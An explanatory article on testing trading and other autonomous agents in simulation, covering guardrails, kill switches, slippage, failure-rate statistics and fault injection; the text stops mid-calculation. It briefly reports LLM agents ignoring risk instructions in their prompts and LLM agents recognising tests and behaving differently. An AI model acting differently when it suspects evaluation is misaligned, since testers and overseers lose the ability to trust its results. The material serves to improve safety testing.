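# Safety testing of autonomous agents in simulated environments

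## Agents, guardrails, kill switches and simulators

Safety testing in simulation means running an autonomous agent in an artificial environment before letting it act where its mistakes cost money or injure people. Testers check what the agent does and whether its safeguards stop it when they should. Trading firms, makers of automated vehicles, and developers of agents built on large language models (LLMs), which read text and produce text or commands, all test this way. Trading agents have already reached the public. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a figure from the US broker Robinhood, which reported more than 150,000 accounts with such agents by September 2026.

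Suppose an operator gives an agent a $100,000 account, one stock to trade, a loss limit of 3% and a kill switch, then tests it in simulated calm markets, rallies and crashes. Whenever the account falls 3% below its starting value, the safeguard sells the stock and the loss comes out at 3%. Whenever somebody presses the kill switch, trading stops. The agent passes every test, and the operator now wants to connect it to a real exchange. Code that rejected an oversized order in simulation will very probably reject it there too. The loss is less certain to stay at 3%, because that depends on somebody buying the stock at the right price, and in the simulation the program supplied the buyer.

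### The agent and its controls

As used here, an autonomous agent is a program that repeatedly observes, decides and acts without a person approving each action. The EU's definition of algorithmic trading is broader. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, trading counts as algorithmic once a computer picks the price, timing or size of an order, even if a trader then approves it. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop in which an LLM-based agent takes in market information, stores experience, reasons about a decision, executes a trade and learns from the outcome.

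A guardrail is any rule or mechanism that restricts what the agent may do. It can be an instruction, such as a line in an LLM's prompt telling it never to lose more than 3%, but an instruction works only as far as the model follows it. It can also be a hard limit on orders, positions or losses, which code enforces and the agent cannot override. ESMA applies much the same test to human traders. It does not count a block as hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it, and it says traders should not be able to avoid a block by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

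There is some evidence that the difference matters in practice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, cite an experiment in which six LLMs each traded $10,000 on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. The models frequently ignored the risk guidance in their prompts. What held was the code: a 15% cap on the share of the account in any one market, and checks that the account could pay. That is six models on one exchange, but published designs often lack even this much. Wang and Saxena examined seven trading agents with public code and found no stop-loss or position limit outside the LLM in any of them. (None of the seven contained code for sending real orders either, so anyone deploying one would have to build that part anyway, and could add limits there.)

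A kill switch stops an agent from acting. In trading, it usually blocks new orders and cancels those still waiting. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by the futures industry's trade association, FIA, defines it the same way. Article 12 of the EU's technical rules, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, similarly requires a firm to be able to cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately. This requirement doesn't cover shares the firm already owns. If the agent holds $97,000 of stock when somebody presses the switch, the account still holds the stock afterwards and keeps losing money if the price keeps falling.

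So "3% loss limit" is an incomplete specification. A halt stops trading and keeps the position; a liquidation sells it. The trading agent that Wang and colleagues built has both. Its stop-loss closes any position whose loss exceeds a fixed fraction of what the position cost. A separate rule looks at the drawdown of the whole account, the fall from its peak:

$$\text{drawdown} = \frac{W_{\max} - W}{W_{\max}}$$

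where $W$ is the account's current value and $W_{\max}$ its highest value so far. When the drawdown passes a threshold, the rule freezes new positions and leaves the old ones open. An account that started at $100,000, rose to $110,000 and fell back to $106,700 has a drawdown of 3% and a profit of 6.7%, so the operator also has to decide what the 3% refers to.

Suppose an agent reads prices and decides to buy 500 shares. An instruction in the prompt can affect only this decision. Before the order goes out, the firm's risk code checks it against hard limits. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a gate, which checks an order at this point, from a detector, which inspects the stream of orders afterwards and raises an alert. FIA describes gates in up to three places, at the trader, the broker and the exchange. It recommends that a position limit count open orders as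 well as current holdings, because several open orders could otherwise fill together and take the account over its limit.

The decision changes nothing outside the firm until the exchange matches the order with someone else's. A cap on order size acts before the match, while a loss limit acts after it. To apply a loss limit, the code has to detect a loss that has already occurred and, to liquidate, send a new order into the same market. The kill switch cuts the path between agent and exchange, but it needs a working connection to do so. FIA notes that if the firm's network fails badly enough, the only mechanical way left to remove its orders is an exchange service that cancels them when the connection drops.

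An emergency stop also cannot wait for an LLM's response. Wang and Saxena put the required reaction time at under 0.1 milliseconds for high-frequency trading and about ten seconds for daily trading. TradingAgents, a popular published design, takes over 240 seconds per decision.

Other agents have controls in the corresponding places. A software agent acts through tools, which are other programs it can call. A permission check on each call serves as the gate, and revoking the agent's passwords serves as the kill switch. Stopping an automated vehicle is itself a manoeuvre, and cutting its power at speed could be worse than letting it carry on.

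### An order book in five lines

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, a list of the buy and sell orders waiting at each price. Those are limit orders, each with a worst acceptable price. A market order has no such price and takes the best one on offer. Suppose the agent has bought 1,000 shares at $100. The price slides, and when the highest bid reaches $97.00 the account is down 3% and the hard limit sends a market order to sell everything. At that instant the book (the numbers are made up) looks like this:

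| Shares wanted | Bid price | Ask price | Shares offered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | $97.00 | $97.10 | 200 |
| 200 | $96.80 | $97.30 | 300 |
| 200 | $96.50 | $97.50 | 300 |
| 200 | $96.00 | $97.80 | 400 |
| 200 | $95.00 | $98.00 | 500 |

The spread is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, here 10 cents, and the mid price is the point halfway between them, $97.05. The agent's order sells 200 shares at $97.00, then 200 at $96.80, and so on down the column, for an average price of $96.26. The account is left with $96,260, a loss of 3.74%, even though the limit triggered at the right moment and the code worked as its programmer intended.

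Slippage is the difference between the price expected at the decision and the price obtained, in this case 74 cents a share. Liquidity is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price much. This order book has little liquidity, since buyers want only 400 shares within 20 cents of the best bid and the agent has to go down to $95.00 to sell the other 600. Market impact is the price change that one's own trading causes. The agent's single order has used up all five bids, so the best bid is now somewhere below $95, a fall of more than two dollars. Whether it recovers depends on whether other traders see a bargain or see bad news and cancel their own bids.

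Latency is the delay between an event and the moment the response to it takes effect, including the time taken to decide. If other sellers take the two best bids while the agent's order is on its way, the agent sells its first 600 shares at $96.50, $96.00 and $95.00 and the last 400 below $95, for a loss of more than 4.5%. Ordinary investors face the same problem. FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, advises them in *Regulatory Notice 16-19* to tell customers that a stop price is not guaranteed, because a stop order becomes a market order once the market reaches that price.

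### Kinds of simulated test

The table lists the market tests very roughly from least to most realistic, followed by the software and driving equivalents. The order is loose because a test can be realistic in some respects and crude in others.

| Test | What is real | What is invented | Does the environment react to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Past prices | The agent's fills | No |
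| Market replay | Past orders and cancellations | The matching of the agent's orders against them | Only in that its orders use up waiting ones |
| Agent-based market simulator | Matching rules, sometimes past prices as an anchor | The other traders | Yes, by rules the programmer chose |
| Paper trading | Current prices | Money and fills | No |
| Simulated tools or workplace | The agent, often the software it operates | Files, colleagues, customers, consequences | Yes, though a script or another model plays the people |
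| Driving simulation | The driving software, sometimes recorded road scenes | Vehicle physics, other road users | Only if the other road users are programs too |

*How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes how a simple backtest fills every order at the last traded price or the mid price. In the example above, it would fill all 1,000 shares at $97.05, for a loss of 2.95%, comfortably inside the limit. Better backtests subtract costs, but only 47 of the 80 studies in Xia and colleagues' survey that tested a complete trading loop reported explicit transaction costs.

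Market replay is more realistic. Balch and colleagues ran one with three programs: an exchange that keeps the book, a replayer that submits the historical orders at their recorded times, and the strategy under test. One hour of data for a single stock contained 86,615 events. An agent selling into such a book would work its way down the bids and get $96.26, so replay catches the slippage that the backtest misses. But the next recorded order still arrives as though the sale had never happened. *Get Real* (2019) explains that historical data cannot contain the market's response to orders that nobody placed. *Market Making with Scaled Beta Policies* (2022) defends replay on the assumption that small orders hardly disturb later ones. That seems fair for an agent trading ten shares, but it is a bad assumption for one that has just emptied five price levels.

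Agent-based simulators replace the recording with programmed traders. In *ABIDES* (2019), when a background trader wakes, it cancels its unfilled orders and requests the last price from the exchange. It has its own noisy estimate of the stock's value, taken from historical trades, and places a limit order on the assumption that the price will move towards that estimate. These orders together determine the price, so a large sale by the tested agent changes what the others do next. Testers can also produce a crash on demand. However, it is hard to calibrate the simulator, which means choosing the traders' rules and numbers so that the simulated market resembles a real one. Balch and colleagues, who used *ABIDES* for their comparison, concede that it is unclear how realistic the resulting market is.

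Paper trading uses live prices and simulated money. *An Agent-Based Financial Market Simulator for Evaluation of Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (Hu and Watt, 2014) describes a simulator that offers it as a second mode, matching a user's orders against live quotes from real exchanges. Paper trading exposes the agent to news and prices that nobody selected in advance. But it is no better than a backtest for testing market impact, because the orders never reach the exchange and so cannot move its prices.

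A simulated workplace for a software agent has an advantage over other simulators because testers can often copy the real thing. The file system in a sealed-off copy of a server behaves like the original, and a deleted file is gone. The people, and any harm that would reach them, are invented. An LLM agent may also recognize that it is being tested, which is called test recognition or evaluation awareness, and act differently as a result. Driving simulators also have the replay problem. If the software brakes earlier than the human driver did in the recording, the recorded car behind keeps its speed and drives through the software's car. The difference between how an agent behaves or fares in simulation and in operation is called the sim-to-real gap.

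### Three claims a test may support

When an operator reports that an agent "passed", the word can cover three different claims, and they need different evidence.

One is that the control works as coded. To test this, the operator sets the account's value to $96,999 and checks whether the sell order goes out and whether the code rejects new purchases. Realistic prices add little here. Hu and Watt provide special order books that always fill an order completely, partly or slowly, so the tester knows the correct response beforehand. A pass should carry over to live trading as long as the code, settings and connections stay the same, but it doesn't show that the code was a good idea. Nandi and colleagues describe a gate that works exactly as coded but checks each order separately, so it rejects an order for 60 lots (a lot is a standard trading unit) and accepts six orders for 10 lots at the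 same price.

Another claim is that the agent behaves acceptably in the tested situations. Support for this claim depends on which situations the tester thought of, whether there were enough runs to draw a statistical conclusion, and whether the tester separated the agent's behavior from the gate's. If a gate blocks every order that a detector would flag, the detector raises no alerts, whatever the agent attempts. Nandi and colleagues therefore warn against reading zero alerts as compliance. The operator has to look at the rejected orders as well as the executed ones. If the simulated account never came near its 3% loss limit, the log contains no evidence of how the agent behaves near that limit.

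Most operators care about whether the outcome in operation will be acceptable. For the $100,000 account, that means the size of the loss after the limit triggers, which depends on the bids in the book at that moment, the delay before the order arrives and the reactions of other traders. The simulator's author either supplied these conditions or left them out. The operator can therefore report from the simulated tests that the sell order goes out when the account is down 3%, but not that the account will lose no more than 3%.

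## How much a run without failures proves

Suppose the operator simulates 1,000 trading days, counts a day as a failure if the account loses more than 4%, and sees no failures. An agent that fails on one day in 2,000 on average would still produce this result about 60% of the time, so the operator needs to know how high the true failure rate could be.

### From zero failures to three over n

If each session fails with probability $p$, and the sessions are independent, then all $n$ of them come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to rule out any $p$ that would give the observed record less than a 5% chance. The highest rate left over solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

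$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. For 1,000 sessions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this kind of test as well established, typically in mechanical and electrical engineering.

Because the agent will trade every day, even a small daily failure rate adds up. At 0.3% a day, the chance of at least one failure in a year of 250 trading days is $1 - 0.997^{250}$, or 53%. To bound the yearly chance at 1%, the operator has to bound the daily rate at about 0.004%, which takes about 75,000 sessions without a failure.

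| Clean sessions | Highest daily failure rate not ruled out | Chance of a failure within 250 days at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 25.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 7% |
| 75,000 | 0.0040% | 1% |

75,000 sessions are 300 years of trading. A simple rule-based agent may get through them quickly. TradingAgents, which takes over 240 seconds per decision, would need 208 days of uninterrupted computing even if it made only one decision per session. (The same arithmetic produces the enormous mileages that people quote for proving an automated vehicle safe.)

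The 95% confidence level is easy to misread. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses it for a product, sold by its authors' company, that can let a software agent act unattended after ten clean approvals in a row. At that level, ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 25.9%, but 25.9% is not the probability that the eleventh run fails. Somebody who considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand would put that probability at 1/12, or 8.3%. Still, ten runs barely distinguish an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails.

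The method still gives an upper bound on the failure rate when some sessions fail. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives the general form. After $k$ failures, the bound is the highest failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing $k$ or fewer failures. For one failure in 1,000 sessions, it is 0.47%. If the operator then repairs the agent, the count of sessions and failures should restart from zero, because the earlier sessions tested a different program.

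### When 1,000 sessions count as 20

The calculations above assume that sessions are independent. Suppose the operator has only 20 simulated price paths and runs the agent 50 times on each. If the path alone determines whether the agent fails, repeating a path adds no information, so the operator has only 20 independent observations and the bound rises from 0.3% to 13.9%.

Usually the truth lies somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use an approximate correction for samples that come in clusters of $m$:

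$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions on the same path. With $m = 50$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 sessions are worth about 170, and the bound is about 1.8%. The formula was made for averages, so for a record without failures it is only a rough guide. There is also an awkward problem with applying it: if nothing failed, the data contain no information about how failures cluster, and the operator has to guess $\rho$. The cautious choice is to count paths.

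Reusing a random seed can cause the same problem and is harder to notice. A simulator usually generates its background traders' behavior from a seed, a starting number that fixes all later "random" draws. If the agent is deterministic and the script doesn't change the seed between sessions, 1,000 sessions will all be identical and provide no more evidence than one.

When the operator tests one agent, every session can use the same LLM, because that LLM is part of what they are testing. But the operator can't count pooled results from ten agents built on one LLM as results from ten independent designs. They also can't assume that 100 live accounts using that LLM will fail on different days, because if one copy misreads a news item, the others will probably misread it too.

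*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) instead starts from the number of runs, $n$, and seeks the least confidence an assessor should have after them, with examples from nuclear plant protection and automated vehicles. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* treats its thresholds as minimums, because correlation can only raise the number of runs needed. It also notes that every run in its record had a human reviewer who could reject a bad action before it counted, which testers could easily miss when reading a log. The clean record is therefore evidence about the agent and the reviewer together, but the product runs without the reviewer.

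### Looking for failures on purpose

If the agent fails only in crashes, and crashes are rare, ordinary sampling spends nearly all its sessions on days when nothing could have gone wrong. Importance sampling generates the dangerous days more often and corrects for having done so. Let $\theta$ stand for the conditions of a session, $\mu_n(\theta)$ for their normal probability and $\mu_p(\theta)$ for the probability with which the tester generates them. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be 1 if the session fails and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate is

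$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\theta_i)\,\ell(\theta_i), \qquad w(\theta) = \frac{\mu_n(\theta)}{\mu_p(\theta)}$$

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* that this estimate is right on average. In their proof, averaging $w\ell$ over sessions from $\mu_p$ multiplies it by $\mu_p$, which cancels the denominator of $w$ and leaves the average of $\ell$ under normal conditions.

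Suppose one day in 1,000 is a crash day, and the agent fails on 10% of crash days and never on other days. Its true failure rate is 0.01%, so 1,000 one-day sessions with crashes at their normal frequency would most likely contain no failures. If the tester instead makes half the sessions crash days, about 50 of those 500 sessions will fail. Weighting each failure by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 gives an estimated failure rate of 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.01%, which matches the true rate.

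The estimate is good, but its guarantee is fairly weak. Each calm session now has a weight of almost 2, so a single failure on a calm day would have raised the estimate from 0.01% to 0.21%. The tester has also seen only 500 calm days, so by the rule of three, the failure rate on such days, which make up nearly all of real trading, could still be as high as 0.6%. Dietrich and colleagues derive a bound that holds for any finite number of samples. Here it is about 1.7%, which is looser than the 0.3% bound from 1,000 ordinary sessions without failures.

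Their method does better when ordinary sampling would also find failures. They tested a car braking behind another, using starting positions that a simplified model had classed as safe on the assumption of hard braking. The simulated car braked more gently than that. The gap between the bound and the true failure rate shrank roughly in proportion to $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for ordinary sampling. Choosing which conditions to oversample requires some knowledge of where the failures are, and Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that accelerated sampling may produce misleading probabilities.

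Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures instead of estimating how often failures occur. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) let a learning algorithm control the disturbances in a simulation, such as the wind or the movements of other aircraft. The algorithm searches for the most probable path to a failure. It needs no access to the tested system's internals, and one version needs only control of the simulator's random numbers. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, to find likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft. They also searched for encounters in which the new system failed and its predecessor did not, which is a useful comparison when replacing a working agent. In a market simulator, the algorithm would control other traders' orders and message delays.

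Lee and colleagues look for probable paths to failure because a sufficiently hostile environment can defeat almost any agent. An oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment, and a stock can always halve in price before a stop-loss order arrives. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the method still tends to return unavoidable failures and to repeat the same kinds. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found more varied failures.

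A search algorithm steers towards failure, so 40 failures in 1,000 attempts don't imply a failure rate of 4%. The path it finds can also be much less likely than the failure itself. The most likely path might have a probability of one in a billion, while a million slightly different paths lead to the same failure and together have a probability approaching one in 1,000. The search shows the operator that a weakness exists and provides an example to debug, but the operator needs a separate estimate of how often the failure will occur under normal conditions. A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none, and the rule of three doesn't apply, because the search didn't draw its sessions from normal conditions.

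### From the simulated rate to the real one

Everything so far bounds the failure rate in the simulator. To say something about the real market, the operator needs a measure of how much the two differ. The total variation distance $d$ between simulated and real histories is the largest difference in probability, over all possible events, between one and the other. "The account loses more than 4% today" is one such event, so

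$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure}) \le P_{\text{sim}}(\text{failure}) + d$$

Suppose the simulator matches reality perfectly on 19 days out of 20, and on the remaining day something happens that it leaves out, such as most buyers cancelling their bids at once. Then $d$ is 0.05, and the bound on the real failure rate is 0.3% plus 5%, or 5.3% a day, which would be about 13 failures a year. With a million clean sessions, the first term falls to 0.0003% but the second is still 5%, because more runs reduce only the uncertainty about the simulator, which was already small.

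This is a worst case, since the agent might cope well with the days that the simulator leaves out. The distance $d$ can also be large because the two sets of histories differ in ways that don't affect the agent. Vincent and colleagues use a less demanding measure that compares only the distribution of outcomes. For failures, it reduces to assuming that the real rate exceeds the simulated one by at most some number $\alpha$, which, like $d$, stays in the bound however many simulations one runs. They acknowledge that choosing $\alpha$ may be difficult. I think the problem is more serious, because to check that $\alpha$ is below 0.3%, the operator has to know the real failure rate to about that precision. That would take on the order of 1,000 real trading days, which the simulation was supposed to save.

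Small errors also add up. If the simulator's distribution for the next minute is off by up to $\varepsilon$ in total variation, whatever has happened before, the distance over a 390-minute trading day can reach $390\varepsilon$. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.05 for the day, the error in each minute can be no more than about 0.00013. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) has a similar formula for expected cost, in which the gaps at each step accumulate.

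The evidence for their safety guarantee comes from the real environment, where an older agent already known to be safe keeps running, so the guarantee doesn't depend on that formula. Developers train the new agent in simulation, then use importance sampling again, this time to reweight the old agent's real records by how much more or less likely the new agent would have been to take the same actions. They deploy the new agent only if the resulting upper bound on its expected cost is below a limit. A bad simulator slows this process, because more candidates fail or need more data, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

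For trading, the method works only if the records contain the actions in question. If the old agent never sold more than 50 shares at once, reweighting its records can't show what happens when the new one sells 1,000. The method also assumes that the real environment doesn't change over time, which is unlikely in a market. In all three experiments, the "real" environment was a second simulator.

### The best of 100 settings

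If 100 trading strategies all have a true average return of zero, their backtest results will scatter around zero by luck. If the results are independent and roughly normal, the best of the 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. In a one-year backtest, that is a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the variability of returns) of about 2.5, which would look excellent even though the strategy is worthless.

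The same thing happens with safety results. Suppose an operator tries 100 combinations of stop-loss, position limit and drawdown threshold, each in 1,000 fresh sessions, and every combination has a true failure rate of 0.3%. Each combination has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so about five will do so, and the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. The operator picks one of these and reports a failure rate below 0.3% at 95% confidence, but that confidence level is valid only for a combination chosen before the tests.

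Vincent and colleagues make this point with 100 identical robot controllers, where choosing the "best" is meaningless. Their correction keeps 95% confidence after choosing among $m$ candidates by computing each bound at a confidence of $0.95^{1/m}$, which is 99.95% for 100 candidates. With 1,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.3% to 0.75%. That is tolerable if the operator remembers how many combinations there were.

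Backtests are worse, because every combination of settings uses the same past prices. A 4% stop-loss may look better than a 3% one just because it didn't sell on a handful of days when the stock fell 3.5% and recovered by the close. Running the backtest again doesn't help, because it repeats the same days. Choosing a method because it fits chance events in the past data is called backtest overfitting.

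*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how 18 papers on LLM trading handle six threats to validity, and found none that corrected for the number of configurations tried. One of the systems, FinMem, used the risk setting that earned the most during the test period. The FinMem paper also reports five repeated trials and a significance test, but neither addresses how the setting was picked. In an example from the review, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and five runs of each make 60 results. Picking the configuration with the best five-run average is a choice among 12, while picking the best single run is a choice among more than 12. In either case, rerunning the configurations doesn't add another market history.

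The tests covered little market history. Of the ten papers with real prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. Four papers according to the review's text, or six according to one of its tables, gave separate results for at least two kinds of market period. An LLM may also have learned about a past crash during training, in which case a backtest over that crash doesn't test how the agent handles a surprise. Of the 16 papers to which this problem applied, 11 reported nothing relevant about it. The 18 papers are a hand-picked sample, and Xu and colleagues judged what the papers report, so an undocumented safeguard would count as missing. Still, a reader of those papers can't tell how much of the reported performance is due to selection.

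Two existing tools could help. The deflated Sharpe ratio compares the winner's result with the best result expected by luck from the same number of tries. It needs an estimate of how many tries were effectively independent, which is hard to make when most of them are small variations on one prompt. The probability of backtest overfitting is how often the winner on one part of the history falls below the median on the rest. If all the settings are equally good, this will happen about half the time. An operator could compute it for stop-loss settings as easily as for strategies, using the largest drawdown in place of the return. They would need results for every setting in every period, including discarded settings.

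Repeating a test until the agent passes is selection too. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* calculates that 59 clean runs in a row rule out a failure rate of 5%. In the product it describes, a rejection resets the count to zero. An agent that fails exactly 5% of the time will therefore get its 59 clean runs eventually, after 392 runs on average. The paper presents 392 as the number of human approvals needed, but it is also the average number of runs before the rule releases an agent it was meant to keep out.

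Tangri and Calliess handle repeated testing by fixing one error budget for the agent's whole life. In the simplest version, the first test may use half of the budget, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on, so the fractions never add up to more than one, however many updates there are. If we apply this schedule to clean sessions with a total budget of 5%, the tenth version of an agent would need about 2,560 of them to support the 0.3% bound, compared with about 1,000 for a single test. That seems a fairly small amount of extra testing in return for being able to keep updating the agent.

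### Claims that need no sample

Some claims about safeguards don't depend on sampling at all. Consider a position limit $L$ that counts open orders. The code records the current holding $x$ and the open buy orders $b$, and accepts a new buy order for $q$ shares only if

$$x + b + q \le L$$

If $x + b$ starts at or below $L$, it stays there. The rule above prevents an accepted order from taking it over the limit. When an order fills, shares move from $b$ to $x$ without changing the sum, and cancellations and sales only reduce it. Since $b$ is never negative, the holding never exceeds $L$ for any sequence of orders and any prices, including ones no simulator has produced.

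Lee and colleagues note that proofs of this kind can rule out every violation within a model but are difficult to extend to large, complex systems. A position check is small enough to prove this way, but the proof assumes that the recorded holding matches the exchange's records and that the code finishes checking one order before it starts on the next. It also covers only quantities that the code controls, so it doesn't cover the size of a loss.

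A single counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all cases. If the operator claims that the gate never lets through more than 50 lots at one price, one log with six accepted orders for 10 lots each at that price disproves it, even if a search found the case and many clean sessions came before it. The operator only has to check that the real gate could receive the same six orders. If the counterexample is a loss, they also have to check that the price movement behind it wasn't an artifact of the simulator.

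## Testing limits and kill switches as software

The proof for the position limit assumed that the firm's record of its holdings matches the exchange's, and that the code finishes checking one order before it starts on the next. Testers can try to break both assumptions with a simulated exchange and faulty messages. They don't need the agent for this, because a script can send exactly the orders they want, including ones the agent might propose once in a million sessions.

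### Values around a limit

Programmers often get boundaries wrong, so testers try values just below, at and just above each limit. With a limit of 1,000 shares, 600 already held and open buy orders for another 300, the code should accept a new order for 99 or 100 shares and reject one for 101. For the 3% loss limit, the operator sets the account's value to $97,001, $97,000 and $96,999, and the sell order should go out in the last two cases. If the programmer wrote "more than 3%" instead of "at least 3%", the result at $97,000 can depend on rounding. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 1 − 97,000/100,000 comes out slightly above the computer's value for 0.03, while 3,000/100,000 comes out equal to it. The faulty rule triggers with the first formula but not the second, although the two are mathematically equal. Counting in whole cents avoids the rounding problem.

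Passing a test shows only that the control works for the type of order tested. FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that excluded some order types from their price controls, including certain orders for the market close, so the tester has to repeat the boundary tests for every order type and trading session. Some programs also split a large "parent" order into small "child" orders. ESMA expects limits on both, plus a check on the running total of child orders, because a program stuck in a loop could keep sending child orders that are each within the limit. To test this check, the tester can enter a parent order for 1,000 shares, make the program send eleven child orders for 100 shares each, and see whether the control rejects the eleventh.

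Controls that pass their tests separately can still interfere with each other. Suppose the account simultaneously breaches its loss limit, which should trigger a sale of the stock, and its drawdown limit, which freezes trading. If the freeze blocks every order, the stock can't be sold. A $50,000 cap on order value would also reject a single order to sell $97,000 of stock, and a price collar, which blocks orders too far from a reference price, might reject the sale if the market is crashing. A message limit can also interfere with the kill switch. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires algorithmic trading firms to cap their messages, counting cancellations as well as new orders, so an agent that has used up its allowance could leave none for cancelling its orders. One solution is to block purchases but allow sales and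 cancellations, though the tester then has to check that a sale can't exceed what the account holds.

These tests don't show that the limit is sensible. A cap of 1,000 shares passes the boundary test at any share price, but it allows a $5,000 order in a $5 stock and a $500,000 order in a $500 stock. FINRA suggests testing a large order in a thinly traded or high-priced security. It also criticizes firms that set size limits without considering how long the market takes to replace the orders that a trade has used up.

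### Fault injection and replay

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how a system responds. To test a trading control this way, the tester can put a small program between the control and the simulated exchange to delay, drop, repeat or reorder messages.

Testing can start with the price feed. If it freezes at $100 while the simulated market falls to $95, the control calculates a loss of zero and does nothing. It should detect that the last price is too old, block new purchases and alert somebody. A missing price can be worse. Code that treats it as zero will calculate a total loss and sell everything, while code that stores it as "not a number" may never trigger, because checking whether such a value is above or below a limit always returns false. FINRA recommends having a substitute ready, such as the last sale or the previous day's closing price. That is reasonable for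 rejecting an order at ten times the market price, but a loss limit that uses yesterday's close will miss all of today's loss.

If the control sends an order to buy 100 shares and the connection fails before an answer arrives, the firm can't tell whether the order or its confirmation was lost. If it sends a new order, it may end up with 200 shares. If every order carries a unique number and the exchange rejects repeats, the firm can safely resend the same one. The tester should drop the outgoing order in one run and the returning confirmation in another, and check that the account holds 100 shares after the resend in both.

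The exchange can also send duplicate messages. If its report of a 500-share purchase arrives twice and the control counts it twice, the control records a holding of 1,000 shares. When the control later liquidates the account, it sells 1,000 shares and creates a new risky position, because the account now owes 500 shares and loses money if the price rises. The tester has to check the simulated exchange's records to catch this, since the control's own log will show that the position was closed.

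Restarts can remove a limit without any visible error. Suppose the agent stops at $97,000, somebody restarts the program, and the program takes the current account value as its new starting point. The limit now allows a fall to $94,090, and another restart at that point would allow a fall to about $91,267. The test is to trigger the stop, shut the program down, start it again and confirm that it still does not trade. Testers should also crash the program between steps. If it crashes after sending an order but before recording it, it will restart with no record of that order. Recording the order first is safer, since the worst result is a record of an order that was never sent, which the firm can check with the exchange.

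Replay feeds a recorded sequence of messages back into the control. The market replay in the first section used other traders' orders, but this recording also contains the firm's own orders, the confirmations and any faults, so a programmer can reproduce a failure and check that the repair works. The clock has to come from the recording too, or the timing will differ. If an LLM agent sent the orders, the tester replays the original ones, because the model might produce different orders if run again. Replay becomes unreliable once the repaired control blocks an order that the old version let through, because the recording still contains a report that the order was filled. From that point, the tester needs a simulated exchange that can respond to what the new version does.

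### From trigger to restart

A kill switch has several parts that can fail separately. The table lists them in the order in which they matter during a stop.

| Part | What a simulator tests well | What needs the real connection or a live drill |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Whether the condition or button starts the stop | Whether the live feed and settings match the tested ones |
| Authority | Which accounts may stop or restart the agent | Whether an authorized person is reachable |
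| Transmission | Whether the command reaches every program that sends orders | The broker's systems and the actual network |
| Cancelling open orders | Whether the control requests every cancellation and handles refusals | How the exchange responds, and how fast when it is busy |
| Orders in flight | What happens for any delay the tester chooses | Actual delays and order of arrival |
| Remaining positions | Whether the control holds or sells as specified | The price obtained |
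| Restart | Whether the stop persists until somebody lifts it | Whether the firm's records match the broker's |

A kill switch can miss orders that are still on their way to the exchange. If orders take 0.1 seconds to arrive and the agent sends 50 a second, about five are in transit when somebody presses the switch. A cancellation command on a faster connection overtakes them. The exchange cancels every order it has, and then the five arrive and stay open. The firm therefore has to block new orders first, cancel, wait, ask the exchange what is still open, and cancel again. This failure never appears in a simulator that delivers every message instantly and in order. Adjustable delays make it possible to simulate, but the operator still has to measure the real delays.

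A firm's authority to stop an algorithm depends on people as well as passwords. RTS 6 requires that compliance staff either have access to the kill switch or can always contact someone who does, and that the firm periodically test its contact procedures outside trading hours. The firm needs a drill to find out whether the night manager answers the phone, because a simulator can confirm only that the manager's password works. If an outside vendor runs the algorithm, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent.

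The firm can test some of the remaining parts with very little money at risk. It can place a real order to buy one share far below the market price, press the kill switch and check that the exchange confirms the cancellation. This uses the real trigger, network and exchange, but it doesn't show how they perform during a flood of orders, when the firm is most likely to need the switch.

### What 30 seconds cost

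Suppose a faulty agent sends 50 buy orders a second of $5,000 each, and all of them fill. Its exposure, the value of what it has bought, grows by

$$50 \times \$5{,}000 = \$250{,}000 \text{ per second}$$

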